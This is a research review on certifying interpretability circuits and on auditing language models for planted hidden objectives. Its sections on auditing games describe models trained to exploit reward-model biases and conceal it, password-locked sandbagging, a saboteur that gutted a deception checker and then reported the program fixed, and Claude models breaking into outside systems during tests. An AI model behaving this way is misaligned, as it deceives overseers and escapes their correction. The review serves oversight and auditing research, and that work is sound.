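Earlier statistical work took a published circuit and asked how good it is. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three demanding tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
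- Minimality: no connection in the circuit is superfluous.

Two circuits that programmers had hand-built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 failed all three. Removing about half the connections in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year didn't make it any less faithful. The discovered circuits were still far better than random ones, and both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections.

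These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that assumption, so a circuit can pass because the sample was too small to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. A certificate instead requires evidence for the claim it certifies, so an auditor with too little data cannot issue one.

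Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but for a single circuit. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. A researcher who checks after every hundred prompts and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. For a 13-head GPT-2 circuit on the two-name task, 102 prompts were enough to certify that it restores over 90 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, and 357 were enough for 95 per cent. Three of those heads alone were certified at the 90 per cent level after 110 prompts, so a high certified score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

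The score also depends on how severe the test is. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognising network from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the two versions while swapping activations between images. The versions agreed 99 per cent of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent. An auditor could honestly certify the smaller network as faithful or find it badly unfaithful, depending on which swaps the claim covers.

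### Why searches disagree

Certificates don't make the circuit search itself more reliable. Méloux and colleagues traced part of its instability to how much the scores it averages vary between prompts. In GPT-2, the exact effect of removing one connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a fast approximation of the kind most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A search averages these scores over a limited set of prompts and keeps the connections above a cutoff, so a slightly different set of prompts can change which connections it keeps.

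The circuit found also depends on the search method. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of the search on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using the task of filling in a later year. Six of the circuits disagreed with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of examples, yet one of these six and the most typical circuit had only about 9 per cent of their combined connections in common.

Two auditors could each certify a different circuit from such searches and both be right, as long as neither claims to have found the only one. Larger samples would not necessarily make the searches agree. In Mahale's comparison of defensible analyses, using the same sample of prompts throughout would have reduced the share of conflicting pairs by only about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the disagreement came from other choices, such as how to measure success. Registering those choices in advance stops an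 auditor from picking the most flattering ones later, but doesn't show that the registered choices were right.

### What stays outside a certificate

In their audits, He and colleagues swapped activations only at the last word of the prompt and let everything else run normally. "Two heads suffice" therefore means that two heads are enough to carry a different answer into the final step, not that they perform the task alone. The model may have computed that answer earlier, in its perceptron layers or at other words, and the certificate doesn't cover that computation.

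A certificate also covers only the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. For the two-name task, the prompts came from 12 sentence templates and 149 names. If an unrelated phrase triggered a backdoor in the model, every certificate for that task would still be correct. Even within the sampled prompts, a 90 per cent threshold allows a different mechanism on up to a tenth of them.

The 5 per cent error level applies to each claim separately. A statement that a circuit has exactly three heads needs three certificates, one that three heads are enough, one that no single head is enough, and one that no pair is enough. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can therefore reach 15 per cent. An auditor who files hundreds of certificates should expect a few mistakes unless the error level is set lower.

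An auditor can rule out that any single attention head or pair of heads is solely responsible for a known behaviour on known prompts. But the auditor can't measure a success rate for a behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so this kind of certificate can't show that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour.

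## Audits of models with a deliberately planted objective

Researchers can still measure how often auditors discover a behaviour they haven't been told about. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors try to find out what it is. Because the first team knows the objective, researchers can check the auditors' answers and see whether the difficulties in the theorems are the ones that stop auditors in practice.

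### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them. For example, if the reward model gave extra points for mentioning bottled water, the language model might recommend bottled water to people who had no use for it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it did so.

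Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. *When are concealment features learned*, an analysis of the replica, lists three stages of training. Training on synthetic documents first taught the model about the reward model's biases. Preference training then taught it to exploit them, and adversarial training taught it to resist questioning.

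*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, recounts that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. To succeed, a team only had to describe the objective correctly. It didn't have to find the smallest circuit behind the objective or rule out every other circuit, so the theorems about those tasks gave no reason to expect the teams to fail.

### Agents that play the same game

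People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language-model agents that can start the same game afresh any number of times. One agent investigates a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it won the game of Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of attempts. Its main weakness was sticking to its first hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both rates may be lower on a new model, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

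Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Feature lists vary with the random seed, so a different sparse autoencoder might not have suggested this hypothesis, but the finding holds either way because the agent checked it.

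A second agent holds hundreds of conversations with the model to look for worrying behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produces many suspicious transcripts that turn out to be harmless or unclear, so a person still has to read them.

### Success rates by tool and by training

The 14 behaviours in AuditBench range from flattering every user to quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each one in four copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Two copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other two from invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method trained them on answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger one also penalised answers that confess.

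The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text from the model. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, another language model writes a wide range of prompts for the tool.

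| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated agent that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way a model was trained affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. With assisted text completion, it succeeded in 87 per cent of runs on the easier group, probably because those models had learned the behaviour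 from plain text. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

White-box tools helped only on easy targets. They raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. The tools did harm partly by distracting the agent. For instance, steering a model towards honesty often made it report misbehaviour it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

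### What the successes needed

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when specific laws come up in conversation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious.

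The agent needed only one feature with a roughly accurate label and the ability to question the model. It didn't need a complete list of features, or the list that the network itself uses. Other tools gave it the same lead more reliably. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 of 16 with each of assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

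Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With assisted user sampling, in which the model has to write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the kind of trigger examples that Kaneko's defence requires and auditors usually lack. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

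### Why auditors failed

A better auditor could have avoided many of these failures with the same evidence, so they had nothing to do with a theorem. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Another model gets more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

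Giving an agent information can also lead it to gather less on its own. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.

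The white-box failure on the model that favours Anthropic researchers comes closer to a theoretical limit. The sparse autoencoder and similar tools read activations on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, there may have been little for the tools to find. Evidence from some inputs doesn't show what a model does on others. Detection wasn't impossible in this case, though, because the right prompt would have solved the problem.

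Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is the best candidate for a failure that theory predicts. In a separate game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. Some of these were password-locked, meaning that they did well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, an auditor sees only weak answers, which a model that really is weak could also give. More queries don't help in that case, as with the small networks that He and colleagues built to have identical outputs. The result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because Taylor, Black and colleagues suspect that they hadn't developed some of their methods far enough. They also say that their locked models may have been too similar to harmless models that simply need better prompting.

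### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

Tools that find planted objectives might be less useful for behaviour that arises by itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts. The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, flags anything unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

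Karvonen and colleagues then gave another language model one transcript and one proposed edit and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also query one of three tools that read the target model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor.

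The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. The outputs almost never stated whether one caused the other. As with SHAP scores, a better way to learn the effect of a change is to make it and run the model.

These tools may still be useful in real audits. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as an odd choice in a short story, and people tend to use the tools for questions that are hard to settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that answers to such questions usually imply a prediction. For example, saying that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive,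 and reporting which parts of the evidence were already visible in the transcript.

### How planted objectives differ from natural ones

The contrast between these results and the auditing games supports the worry that planted objectives are unusually visible. Julian Minder and colleagues, whom Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite, report that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. For example, in the replica of the first auditing game, *When are concealment features learned* examines four features that are more active while the model conceals its objective. One of them is absent from the model before the extra training, so an auditor who compares the two versions could find it quickly. An objective that grew gradually throughout training might not leave a single feature that stands out like this.

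Auditing games can also be harder than real audits. The hardest models in AuditBench were trained specifically to hide the planted behaviour, while a model with an accidental flaw may have had no such training. The success rates are therefore not necessarily an upper limit on how well auditors can do with natural objectives.

Auditors in most games also know that there is something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs.

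The auditor classified all five models correctly, with over 97 per cent confidence that the three saboteurs were guilty and under 50 per cent for each innocent model. Some of the evidence was blatant. When asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of signs and reported that it had fixed the program.

The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged the revealing conversations with the other two, but its overall report omitted them, and the average scores did not separate them from many milder oddities. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As in AuditBench, the automated agent had the evidence but did not make good use of it.

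The test was easy in one important respect because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the innocent models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily Petri's test conversations can be told apart from real use. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised its average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in tests for cheating on coding tasks, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but is only weak evidence about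 a model that is trying to hide.

When an audit finds nothing, the method's success at finding planted objectives is only indirect evidence that the model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method with no false positives. If the method finds 70 per cent of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. If it finds only 22 per cent, the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance is still about 8 per cent. Both figures assume that the method works as well on natural objectives as on planted ones, which nobody has been able to test.

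### Audits whose answer nobody knows

In a real audit, the auditor may not even have examined the relevant data. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, and had scanned about 141,000 of them. The agent missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and these contained a fourth incident.

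Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The earlier failure was due to incomplete coverage. No theorem about explanations predicts it, and better explanations of the model would not have prevented it.

Anthropic's August risk report addresses a much broader question, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, and argues that this risk was low as of July 2026. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the overall conclusion as their best guess, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment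 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model can't carry out a harmful plan without being caught, its objectives matter less. This argument from limited capabilities doesn't require anyone to explain the model's internals, so the theorems about explanations don't affect it. But a model could sandbag, failing tests on purpose to appear incapable, and the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic lists as limitations of its own assessment that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may change suddenly with scale.

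### Reporting findings so that others can check them

The review also shows how much an outside opinion depends on the terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote, though it made no redactions. More access can make the published evidence harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't retrace its reasoning. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen it were unsure what to conclude.

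Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies make no standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

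In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to develop shared guidelines for claims about a model's internal mechanisms. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how the same network works. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where people can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a published study at any time. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful there into guidelines. Another system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

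Some draft guidelines include checks that the theorems imply are needed, such as running an explanation method on a random network and testing an explanation on new inputs. Biologists have had similar minimum reporting rules for gene-expression experiments since 2001.

Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, and they think nobody should rely on such a system until it has been tested in practice. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating these claims along five dimensions, but researchers are still far from agreeing on a single standard.

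Such guidelines mainly help readers judge positive findings. When an audit finds nothing, readers need to know how often the same procedure, with the same tools and effort, finds different kinds of planted objectives, and how often it flags models that have none. A developer can publish those rates without revealing the model's weights or the transcripts of the real audit.
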